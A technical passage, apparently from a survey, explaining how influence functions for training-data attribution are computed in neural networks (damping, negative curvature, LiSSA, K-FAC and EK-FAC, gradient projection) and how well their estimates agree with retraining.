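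Eigenvalues s near −λ make influence scores unstable because s + λ is close to zero. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier 1/(s + λ) is 10,000 at s = −0.0099 and −10,000 at s = −0.0101. Without damping, neither direction would have been a problem. One such direction can dominate every score, and a tiny error in the measured curvature can reverse its contribution. If the negative eigenvalues extend past −λ in a dense spectrum, some are likely to be close to −λ.

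The safe choice is a λ larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, but this can be impractical. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 whose Hessian had a smallest eigenvalue of about −5, while the regularisation was of the order of 10⁻⁴. Damping of 10⁻⁴ would barely change that eigenvalue.

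Raising λ to 6 would make every multiplier positive, but it would also remove most of the information in the Hessian. The multipliers for eigenvalues 1 and 0.001 would be 0.143 and 0.167, whereas without damping they differ by a factor of 1,000. The direction with eigenvalue −5 would get the largest multiplier, 1. As λ grows further, all the multipliers approach 1/λ, and the ranking becomes the one given by the plain inner product of gradients.

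Negative curvature can also cause problems for the conjugate gradient method, one of the two methods Koh and Liang used to solve the equation, because the method assumes that every eigenvalue is positive. Schioppa and colleagues found that scores computed with it had no predictive power in their experiments, and switched to the conjugate residual method, which does not need this assumption.

The choice of λ is thus part of what the score measures, as well as a numerical convenience. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a singular Hessian even in a toy network and computes influence for a range of damping constants. Damping also acts as a penalty on moving away from θ̂. It cannot fix the regression with two weights, because the deleted point's gradient is zero and remains zero whatever it is multiplied by.

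### A nearby stationary point without convexity

Schioppa and colleagues prove that the influence formula does not need the strict convexity that Koh and Liang assumed. Let θ₀ be the trained parameters, and suppose that the loss has continuous second derivatives and that H has no zero eigenvalue at θ₀. Their Theorem 1 then gives the following:

- For every ε close enough to zero, exactly one point Θ(ε) near θ₀ gives the reweighted loss the same gradient that the original loss has at θ₀.
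- Θ(ε) changes smoothly with ε, and its derivative at ε = 0 is −H⁻¹∇L(z).

If θ₀ is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, then Θ(ε) is a stationary point of the reweighted loss. If all the eigenvalues at θ₀ are also positive, both points are local minima for small ε. The proof treats the condition on the gradient as a system with one equation for each parameter. The implicit function theorem applies whenever the system's matrix of derivatives, here H, is invertible, even if some eigenvalues are negative. The theorem also does not require the gradient at θ₀ to be zero, so it covers a model whose training stopped early.

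The theorem holds for ε sufficiently close to zero but gives no bound on how close. In the regression with two weights, H is invertible and the solution stays unique for every ε above −½, but deleting the point means setting ε to −½, where the solution is no longer unique. An eigenvalue very close to zero can make the permitted range of ε very small, and measured spectra contain many such eigenvalues.

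The theorem also doesn't show that retraining reaches Θ(ε). The network with output ab has a stationary point at a = b = 0, where H is invertible. The theorem applies there, and every observation has zero influence because the origin stays stationary however we weight the data. But gradient descent from almost any nearby point moves away and ends on one of the two curves of minima. Even when θ₀ is a minimum, retraining from scratch may end at another one. Schioppa and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than the lack of convexity, and they show that even runs with the same starting weights and batch order can diverge from each other.

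For a singular Hessian, they hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the rest, which gives the pseudoinverse formula. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which training itself leads to this formula. They follow the derivative of the parameters with respect to an example's weight through each update of stochastic gradient descent. If training converges to a local minimum fast enough, the derivative approaches the pseudoinverse influence plus a component in the flat directions. This component depends on the run's history and may never converge.

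Their proof requires the gradient of the reweighted example to have no component in the flat directions. Otherwise there is no curvature to counteract the extra weight, and the parameters drift further with every step. The condition holds for flat directions that come from a symmetry, such as doubling a and halving b. The proof also assumes that the nonzero eigenvalues stay above some positive bound. A finite network may have such a bound, but the power law that Meterez and colleagues measured suggests that it would be tiny, so convergence would be slow.

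Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the result on a small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the influence formula's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those from differentiating through the training run. The query's gradient had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the part that the pseudoinverse misses hardly affected the predictions. This is good evidence that the formula can approximate a derivative without convexity. The experiment did not test predictions of the effect of deleting a training point, which can be wrong even when the derivative is exact.

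### Keeping only the leading eigenvectors

In a real network, the flat directions have no clear boundary, so one has to decide how many directions to keep. Schioppa and colleagues keep the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. They find them with the Arnoldi iteration, which, like the Lanczos method, only multiplies vectors by H. If these eigenvectors are u₁, …, uₖ with eigenvalues s₁, …, sₖ, the influence on the query's loss becomes

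−Σ (uⱼᵀ∇L(query)) (uⱼᵀ∇L(z))/sⱼ.

This avoids dividing by values near zero. For the network with output ab, k = 1 gives the exact answer. Schioppa and colleagues ran 64 iterations and kept 32 directions in their experiments on correcting wrong predictions. The iterations took up to two hours, and scoring the training data then took a few minutes. They also cite earlier work in which the restricted formula was better than the full Hessian for finding mislabeled examples.

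The method keeps an eigenvalue of −5 along with the large positive ones. The inverse of that eigenvalue, −0.2, is a numerically stable multiplier, but it describes how a saddle point moves rather than how a minimum does.

Another drawback of truncation is that it discards the directions in which the parameters move most easily. Measurements by Meterez and colleagues help to judge how much this omits. For the average gradient g, they measured how the terms (uᵢᵀg)²/sᵢ, which sum to gᵀH⁻¹g, shrink along the spectrum. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, rescaled as in Adam, the terms in the tail fell only as i to a power between −0.1 and −0.2. If the terms fell at this rate across the whole spectrum, the leading 1% of directions would supply only about 2% of the sum. The gradient of a single example may behave differently. But a truncated sum can omit most of an influence estimate and still rank examples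 usefully, so success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that the estimates have the right size.

### Averaging over nearby weights

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by replacing the single fitted model with a probability distribution over parameters near it. The density at θ is proportional to

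exp(−Σ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²),

where γ sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around θ̂. They define the influence of z as the derivative of the query's average loss with respect to the weight on L(z, θ) in the sum. Differentiating the average gives

−Cov(L(z, θ), L(query, θ)),

with the covariance taken over this distribution. Extra weight on z makes parameters with a high loss on z less probable. If the query's loss also tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls.

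When the distribution is narrow and roughly normal, its covariance matrix is (nH + γI)⁻¹, and the leading term of the Bayesian influence is

−∇L(query)ᵀ(nH + γI)⁻¹∇L(z).

This is the ordinary damped influence with λ = γ/n, divided by n because the weight here is in units of whole observations. The next term depends on the second derivatives of the two losses, so a point can have influence even if its gradient is zero.

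In the regression with two weights, with γ = 0.1, the covariance of the second point's loss with itself is 0.42, so the Bayesian method predicts that deleting the point will raise its average loss by 0.42. The ordinary estimate is zero. The average loss actually rises by 5.0, because the distribution spreads widely along the line of minima once the point is gone. The Bayesian estimate correctly shows that the point matters, but it is far too small because it extrapolates linearly from the point's full weight.

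To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues take many small gradient steps from θ̂, adding random noise and a pull back toward θ̂ at each step. They record the losses of the training examples and queries along the way. This works for any differentiable network and avoids dividing by zero in flat directions. But if the loss curves downward too strongly for the pull to counter, the samples move away from θ̂ and no longer describe the trained model.

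The method has had mixed results when checked against retraining. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, its linear datamodeling score (LDS) matched that of EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse curvature, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the method scored lower than EK-FAC, and Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. For the largest language models they timed, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on a task with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, but they did not check those scores by retraining. They also have no rigorous rule for choosing γ, which determines the quantity being estimated, as λ does.

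## Computing inverse-curvature products in large networks

Most of the estimates described so far require the vector H⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the query's loss. For a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, H has 10¹² entries. At four bytes each, storing them takes 4 terabytes, and inverting the matrix takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Researchers therefore either solve Hs = v with an algorithm that only multiplies vectors by H, or replace H with a simpler matrix that they can invert.

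### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. One can approximate it by computing the gradient at θ and at θ + tv for a small t and dividing the difference by t. To get Hv exactly, software computes the scalar ∇L(θ)ᵀv and differentiates it with respect to θ, which doesn't require storing a p × p matrix.

For example, take a network with two weights, output ab and loss ½(ab − 5)². The gradient of the loss is ((ab − 5)b, (ab − 5)a). Its inner product with v = (1, 0) is ab² − 5b, which has gradient (b², 2ab − 5). At a = b = 2 this equals (4, 3), the first column of H.

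Koh and Liang use a version of this method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. For a single training example, the product takes about as long to compute as the gradient. But H is an average over all n examples, so an exact product requires a full pass through the data. A random batch of examples gives a faster estimate that is correct on average but noisy, and not every solver works with noisy estimates.

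### Conjugate gradients and conjugate residuals

If all the eigenvalues of H are positive, solving Hs = v is the same as minimizing ½sᵀHs − vᵀs, because the gradient of this expression is Hs − v. The conjugate gradient method minimizes it as follows:

1. Start at s = 0. The residual r = v − Hs is then v, and the first search direction d is also v.
2. Compute Hd and move s by αd, where α = rᵀr/(dᵀHd). This is the lowest point along d.
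3. Subtract αHd from r, which gives the new residual.
4. Set the next direction to the new residual plus β times the old direction, where β is the squared length of the new residual divided by that of the old one. With this β, the new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones.
5. Return to step 2 until r is small.

Without rounding errors, the method finishes in at most p steps, and Koh and Liang note that far fewer usually give a good approximation. But each step needs a product with the full H, because the formulas for α and β assume that H stays the same from step to step, and random batches would change it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore describes the method as inherently a full-batch algorithm.

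A negative eigenvalue causes a different problem, because the expression then has no minimum. Suppose H has eigenvalues 1 and −1 along the two axes, and v = (1.01, 1). The solution is s = (1.01, −1). In the first step, dᵀHd is 1.0201 − 1 = 0.0201, so α is about 100 and s jumps to roughly (101.5, 100.5). The second step reaches the exact solution because there are only two dimensions. In a network with millions of parameters, we have to stop long before step p, when s can be as far from the solution as it was after the first step here.

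The conjugate residual method chooses each step to make the residual as short as possible, which makes sense whatever the signs of the eigenvalues. Its step length is α = rᵀHr/‖Hd‖², whose denominator cannot be negative. In the example, the first step moves s only to about (0.01, 0.01), and the second again reaches the solution. The residual never grows, so stopping early does no harm. This difference probably explains why Schioppa and colleagues got useless scores from conjugate gradients and switched to conjugate residuals. Both methods can still break down, however, and with v = (1, 1) both end up dividing by zero.

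### Stochastic estimation with LiSSA

Koh and Liang found another solver much faster in practice. It comes from an optimization algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues called LiSSA, for "linear time stochastic second-order algorithm". It starts with s = v and repeats the update

s ← v + (I − H)s.

If s stops changing, then Hs = v, so s is the solution. We can see when that happens with a single parameter of curvature h and v = 1, where the solution is 1/h.

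| Number of updates | h = 0.5 | h = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 18.5 |
| 50 | 2.000 | 1,281 |
| Correct answer | 2 | −10 |

For a scalar curvature h, the updates sum the series 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, which converges to 1/h if h lies between 0 and 2. For a matrix H, every eigenvalue must lie in that range. Multiplying H by a small number α brings large eigenvalues into range, and multiplying the final s by α corrects the scale. Negative eigenvalues stay negative for any positive α, so the method needs damping or a curvature matrix without negative eigenvalues.

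Unlike conjugate gradients, this update still works when each step uses the Hessian of a different random training example or small batch. Because the draws are independent, the average result is the same as with the full H. Averaging several runs reduces the noise. For the logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang got accurate estimates from ten runs of 5,000 updates, each using one image. That is 50,000 products, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set. A single run was noisier but still enough to identify the most influential images.

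Networks are harder because their eigenvalues vary so much. The largest eigenvalue limits α, and the smallest ones determine how many updates are needed. If the largest is 10, α can be about 0.1. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, each update removes 0.01% of the remaining error, so reaching 95% of the correct value takes about 30,000 updates.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping the series early, after J terms, is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With α = 0.1 and J = 5,000, this adds 0.002, so a damping of λ = 0.0001 in effect becomes 0.0021, which is 21 times as large.

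Accuracy also depended heavily on α in four of Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1. They point out that LiSSA has done badly in several published comparisons, sometimes worse than the plain inner product of gradients. In principle, LiSSA's only error comes from the solver, so some results that seemed to count against influence functions may instead be due to stopping the solver too early or choosing a poor α.

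The solution s for each query can be reused for every training point. The remaining work is computing each training example's gradient, which takes a backward pass over the whole training set. Solver time grows with the number of queries and gradient time with the size of the training set.

### The Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

For a network with several outputs, the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which leaves out the network's own curvature, is the average over the training data of

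JᵀH_yJ,

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and H_y is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the earlier example of a network with output ab fitted to numbers with a mean of 5, the Hessian at a = b and ab = 5.5 has eigenvalues 11.5 and −0.5. The eigenvalues of G there are 11 and 0. With any positive damping, G + λI has only positive eigenvalues, so both LiSSA (with a suitable α) and conjugate gradients converge.

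G is close to H in very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their parameters. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) points out that in ReLU networks, G and H also agree within each layer, even far from a minimum. The output is linear in the weights of any one layer as long as no unit switches on or off, so the part that G drops involves only pairs of weights in different layers.

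For the usual losses in regression and classification, G also equals the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[∇log p(ŷ) ∇log p(ŷ)ᵀ],

where the average is over the training inputs and over labels ŷ drawn from the model's own predictions. This form is convenient because it involves only gradients. It is tempting to use the actual training labels instead of random ones, which gives a matrix known as the empirical Fisher, but the result can be very different. In logistic regression, an example whose correct label has a predicted probability of 0.9 contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times xxᵀ to F, and so does one whose correct label has a probability of 0.1. Their contributions to the empirical Fisher are 0.01 and 0.81 times xxᵀ. The empirical version therefore gives most weight to the examples that the model gets wrong.

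### K-FAC for one linear layer

The Gauss-Newton matrix G is as large as the Hessian, so we need to simplify further. A common first step is to ignore the curvature between layers. G then becomes block-diagonal, with one block per layer, and we can invert each block separately. For ten layers of equal size, this reduces the work of inversion by a factor of 100.

Each block can still be enormous. A linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 1.1 petabytes. In 2015, to speed up training, James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), a way to compress such a block.

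Consider a layer that multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to produce u = Wa. Let g be the gradient of log p(ŷ) with respect to u.

1. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the output only through uᵢ, and changing it by a small amount changes uᵢ by aⱼ times that amount. Its gradient is therefore gᵢaⱼ, and the gradient for the whole layer is the matrix gaᵀ.

2. The entry of the Fisher matrix for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average product of their gradients, E[gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ].

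3. K-FAC assumes that a and g are statistically independent, so that the average of the product is the product of the averages:

   E[gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ] ≈ E[aⱼaₗ] E[gᵢgₖ].

4. Define A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ggᵀ]. The approximate block is then the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, the matrix formed by replacing each entry of A with that entry times the whole of S.

5. To multiply a vector by the inverse of this block, arrange the vector as a matrix V of the same shape as W. The answer is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

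For the layer above, A and S each have 4,096² entries, or about 3.4 × 10⁷ in total. Together they take up 134 megabytes, and the full block is more than eight million times as large. Inverting both takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, compared with 5 × 10²¹ for the block. Each model needs this inversion only once, since every query uses the same A and S.

The weak point is the independence assumption in step 3. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with a = g = 2 for half the training examples and a = g = 0 for the other half. The true curvature E[a²g²] is 8, but K-FAC gives E[a²]E[g²] = 2 × 2 = 4. If instead a = 2 and g = 0 for half the examples, and a = 0 and g = 2 for the other half, the true curvature is 0 but K-FAC still gives 4.

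### Correcting the eigenvalues

Thomas George and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2018. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S come from those of A and S, and its eigenvalues are all the products of an eigenvalue of A with an eigenvalue of S. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each of them directly:

1. Estimate A and S from the training data, with labels drawn from the model's predictions, and compute their eigenvectors Q_A and Q_S.
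2. Go through the data again. For each example, rotate the layer's gradient into the new coordinates, Q_Sᵀ(gaᵀ)Q_A, and square every entry. The average of these squares is a matrix Λ with one corrected eigenvalue for each weight.
3. For a query whose gradient for the layer is V, compute Q_SᵀVQ_A, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus the damping λ, and rotate back.

For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this requires storing another 1.7 × 10⁷ numbers. In the one-weight example, it gives the correct curvature in both cases.

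It cannot fix the eigenvectors, though. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. Half the examples have a = (2, 1) and g² = 2, and the other half have a = (2, −1) and g = 0. Only the first half contributes to the true block, which is

[4 2; 2 1],

with eigenvalues 5 and 0. K-FAC averages over all the inputs, so the cross terms cancel and it gives eigenvalues of 4 and 1 along the axes. The corrected eigenvalues are also 4 and 1, because those are the diagonal entries of the true block. Along (1, −2) the true block is completely flat, but both approximations have a curvature of 1.6 there.

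### Influence in a model with 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million parameters. To make the problem smaller, Grosse and colleagues included only the weights in a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position in the text separately, and left out the attention layers, which move information between positions.

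They fit A, S and Λ for each MLP layer once, then compute the query's gradient and multiply it by (G + λI)⁻¹ one layer at a time. This takes roughly as long as a backward pass through the model, whereas LiSSA might need thousands of steps, each taking at least that long. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA in their tests. They measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function, which stays close to the trained model, so the comparison doesn't test agreement with full retraining.

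Once the inverse is fast to compute, the training gradients become the bottleneck, because a pretraining corpus is far too large to process again for each query. Grosse and colleagues use two methods to reduce this work. The first computes gradients only for the training sequences that score highest on TF-IDF, a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. This is quick, but it can miss influential sequences that share few words with the query. The second processes dozens of queries together so that they share each training gradient. Even so, the researchers searched only a fraction of the corpus and probably missed some sequences more influential than those they found.

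Holding dozens of queries in memory requires compression too. After multiplication by the inverse, a query's vector for one 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16.8 million entries. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a low-rank matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 32, this takes 262,144 numbers, 98% fewer.

They report that this adds little error, but a later test was less reassuring. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scored 500,000 sentences for each of several grammatical phenomena with a rank-32 version and with two versions that compress gradients by random projection. The rank correlation between the low-rank scores and the others ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the phenomenon. They used only 16 pairs of queries per phenomenon, and since all three versions are approximations, the disagreement does not show which one is inaccurate.

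### Compressing the gradients

Random projection makes training gradients small enough to store, so each needs to be computed only once. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. This approximately preserves inner products, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If a projection with independent random entries reduces two gradients of length 1 to k numbers each, their inner product typically changes by about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096. That error is small relative to an inner product of 0.3 but larger than an inner product of 0.01, which therefore can't be estimated reliably.

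The projection matrix can be too large to use. Reducing the gradient of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers would take a matrix with 69 billion entries. As *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) explains, LoGra and TrackStar avoid this by projecting each layer's gradient from both sides. Multiplying by a 64 × 4,096 matrix on the left and a 4,096 × 64 matrix on the right also reduces the gradient to 4,096 numbers, but the two matrices have only 524,288 entries in total. LoGra implements the projection by adding small auxiliary layers to the network, which keeps memory use low. LoRIF, a more recent method, reduces storage further by keeping only low-rank factors of the projected gradients.

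TrackStar also estimates curvature from the compressed gradients, which takes much less computation than using all the parameters. It averages the outer products of the compressed training gradients, does the same for the query gradients, and mixes the two matrices to downweight directions common to the queries. The gradients use the actual labels, so the result is a compressed empirical Fisher matrix. Finally, TrackStar scales every vector to length 1, which stops examples with unusually large gradients from ranking at the top for every query.

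Projecting before accounting for curvature can lose important information. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the projection adds the two entries of a gradient. For the gradient (1, 1), the exact value of gᵀH⁻¹g is 100.01, nearly all of it from the flat direction. The projected gradient is 2 and the projected curvature is 100.01, so the estimate is 4/100.01 = 0.04. Multiplying the gradient by H^(−1/2) first gives (0.1, 10), which projects to 10.1. The square of this is 102, close to the exact value.

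Sindlinger and colleagues describe a way to do this with little computation using K-FAC. K-FAC and the projection each multiply a layer's gradient by one matrix on each side, so one can combine the matrices in advance and apply both operations at once. The damping changes slightly because each side needs its own. EK-FAC does not allow this shortcut because its corrected eigenvalues no longer split into one factor per side.

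Influcoder avoids computing gradients for most of the data. Kachler and colleagues train a small text encoder to reproduce gradient-based rankings, then compare texts by their encodings. On a 4-billion-parameter model, scoring was 35 times faster than with LoGra. They left H⁻¹ out of the rankings because estimating it can be unstable, so the encoder learns gradient similarity. Its accuracy drops sharply on text unlike its training data.

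### Improving EK-FAC with more iterations

EK-FAC is fast but gives a fixed answer, and more computing time does not improve it. LiSSA keeps improving but is slow. Wang and colleagues combined them in a method called ASTRA. If P is the EK-FAC approximation to G, the update is

s ← s − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)s − v].

The bracket contains the current error in the equation, and a Gauss-Newton-vector product on a random batch is enough to estimate it. Multiplying the error by (P + λI)⁻¹ makes the steps larger in flat directions and smaller in curved ones. If s starts at 0 and α = 1, the first update gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later updates correct it.

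An example with one parameter shows why this is faster. Let the true curvature be 0.001 and the EK-FAC estimate 0.002, with v = 1 and no damping. EK-FAC gives 500, but the correct answer is 1,000. The next two updates give 750 and 875, so the error halves each time. Plain LiSSA with α = 1 would reduce the error by 0.1% per update. If EK-FAC underestimated the curvature by more than half, the updates with α = 1 would diverge, so in practice α has to be smaller.

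Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on two regression tasks, three image datasets and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The training sets had 896 to 6,144 examples. For each task, they measured the LDS by training models on 100 random halves of the data with 10 to 100 seeds per half, for a total of 1,000 to 10,000 models. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping, so the comparison isolates the error in the inverse.

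ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS was around 0.5 on many tasks, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to about 0.6. The largest improvement was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over models. Some of that increase comes from the averaging, but EK-FAC should also be weakest on convolutional layers, because it needs further assumptions there about how gradients at different positions in an image relate to each other.

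ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. For a single query, this adds a modest amount of computation if one is already computing gradients for the whole training set. The added computation is more of a problem with thousands of queries, because each needs its own iterations, whereas EK-FAC's matrices can be reused for every query.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the flat directions contribute. For two of the image tasks, they set λ to 0.0001 and kept only the part of s along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Raising the threshold lowered the LDS. During the iterations, the LDS kept rising after the strongly curved directions had converged. Truncating the spectrum or stopping LiSSA early can therefore harm the ranking of examples as well as the size of the estimates.

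### Which approximation loses the most accuracy

Replacing H with K-FAC involves several approximations, and Hong and colleagues measured how much each one reduces accuracy. They used tanh networks small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed, and trained them on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting, they trained 5,000 models on random halves of the data to compute the LDS. To measure the error of an approximation Ĥ, they multiplied each training gradient by Ĥ⁻¹ and then by the exact H, and checked how far the result was from the original gradient.

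The exact Hessian generally had the highest LDS, with the full Gauss-Newton matrix close behind. Next came the block-diagonal version, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For a network with eight layers, the steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC accounted for these shares of the total increase in error and the total drop in LDS:

| Approximation | Error, 10 epochs | LDS drop, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS drop, 1,000 epochs |
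|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian → Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton → one block per layer | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Blocks → EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC → K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the −2% means that the LDS rose slightly.

The size of an approximation error is a poor guide to how much it lowers LDS. After 10 epochs, switching to Gauss-Newton caused only 4% of the error but most of the drop in LDS. The model still fit many examples badly then, so the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton discards was large. The exact calculation kept negative eigenvalues and ignored only those smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value, so negative curvature seems to have provided useful information in this experiment. After 1,000 epochs the discarded part had almost vanished, and most of the drop in LDS came from ignoring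 curvature between layers and from K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues.

These percentages are shares of a total that changes. By 1,000 epochs the methods' scores had moved close together, so 39% of the drop at that point may be small. Every method scored lower on deeper networks, which also had stronger curvature between layers. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers or check how the results depend on the cutoff of 0.0001.

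Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear gain from the eigenvalue correction. They trained GPT-2-style language models and measured what share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the grammatical phenomenon that a query tested. Averaged over four phenomena, the share was 56.1% with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC at a damping of 0.1, and 55.4% and 55.0% at 0.01. The EK-FAC and K-FAC scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. They used K-FAC for their main experiments because they decided that the improvement did not justify another pass through the training data.

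This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because finding relevant sentences among the top ten is a looser test than predicting the outputs of retrained models. Damping may also hide the effect of the correction. If K-FAC estimates an eigenvalue of 0.001 as 0.002, the multiplier falls from 1,000 to 500 without damping, but only from 9.90 to 9.80 with λ = 0.1. Hong and colleagues used no damping, so errors in small eigenvalues had their full effect.

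Accounting for curvature at all made a clearer difference. In Sindlinger and colleagues' main experiments, K-FAC found the most relevant sentences for all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar did best for factual queries. Gradient similarity without curvature was consistently the weakest of the three.

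## Agreement with retraining, and what the estimate approximates

Solving the linear system accurately does not guarantee that the estimate matches the result of deleting an example and retraining. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the two for one small convolutional network. Three years later, Basu, Pope and Feizi tested the formula on a wider range of networks and often found much weaker agreement.

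### Correlations in small and large networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* starts with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, so that a poor approximation of it could not affect the results. The network had one hidden layer of five units and was trained on the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers, to classify them into three species. After 60,000 iterations of training, one flower at a time was deleted, and the network was trained for another 7,500 steps from the learned weights. For the query with the highest loss, the paper compares the predicted and actual changes in loss across the most influential sixth of the training points.

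The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and 0.51 without it. Weight decay adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Without it the Hessian was singular, so the researchers had to add damping of 0.001, and the predicted parameter changes were much further from the actual ones.

The estimates agreed less well with retraining in larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and Basu, Pope and Feizi suggest that the sharper curvature makes the linear extrapolation less accurate. Using LiSSA instead of the exact inverse Hessian made little difference on Iris, although the difference grew with depth.

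They also trained a convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters on a tenth of the handwritten digits, much as Koh and Liang had done. The estimates for the 100 most influential images again agreed well with retraining. Agreement was much weaker for 100 images around the 30th percentile of the influence scores, so testing only the top images overstates the method's accuracy. Agreement also varied by query, with Spearman correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 even for the most influential images.

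For larger networks, they deleted each of the 40 most influential images and retrained from the learned weights for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations. All columns except the last are for networks with weight decay.

| Network | Digits, highest-loss query | Digits, median-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, median-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query, no weight decay |
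|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Two unrelated lists of 40 points have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about 5% of the time, so many of these values are hard to distinguish from zero. The correlation still clearly declines from the smallest network to the largest on the digits. Correlations were mostly higher on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it is a harder task and the same network is less over-parameterised there. Removing weight decay lowered the CIFAR-10 correlation for LeNet and ResNet-50 but raised it for VGG13 and ResNet-18.

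On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two random queries were below 0.15. The researchers had deleted the 50 most influential images one at a time, training a ResNet-50 for two more epochs after each deletion. In a control with the same extra training but no deletion, one query's loss fell by 0.679 and the other's rose by 0.066. This drift would not affect the correlations if it were identical in every run, but if the drift of 0.679 varied by even 1% between runs, that variation of 0.007 might well exceed the effect of deleting one image in 1.2 million. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the estimates were wrong. Basu, Pope and Feizi suggested deleting groups of images instead, to produce a measurable effect.

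### Repeating the Iris experiment

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) questioned whether network size was the cause. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times at each width and depth and found that neither significantly affected the correlation. The largest eigenvalue still rose with size, which counts against the curvature explanation. Regularization improved the estimates, as in the original experiment.

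However, they did not repeat the experiment exactly. They computed influence for the last layer only, retrained only that layer after each deletion, and chose the 40 training points with the highest loss rather than those with the highest influence. Training the last layer of a classifier is a convex problem however many layers come before it, so this test might miss an effect of depth on influence across the whole network.

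On the larger datasets, the digits and CIFAR-10, their results also agree with the earlier ones. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on the digits, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. So the claim about depth on Iris is in doubt, but both groups found that the estimates agreed poorly with retraining in large networks.

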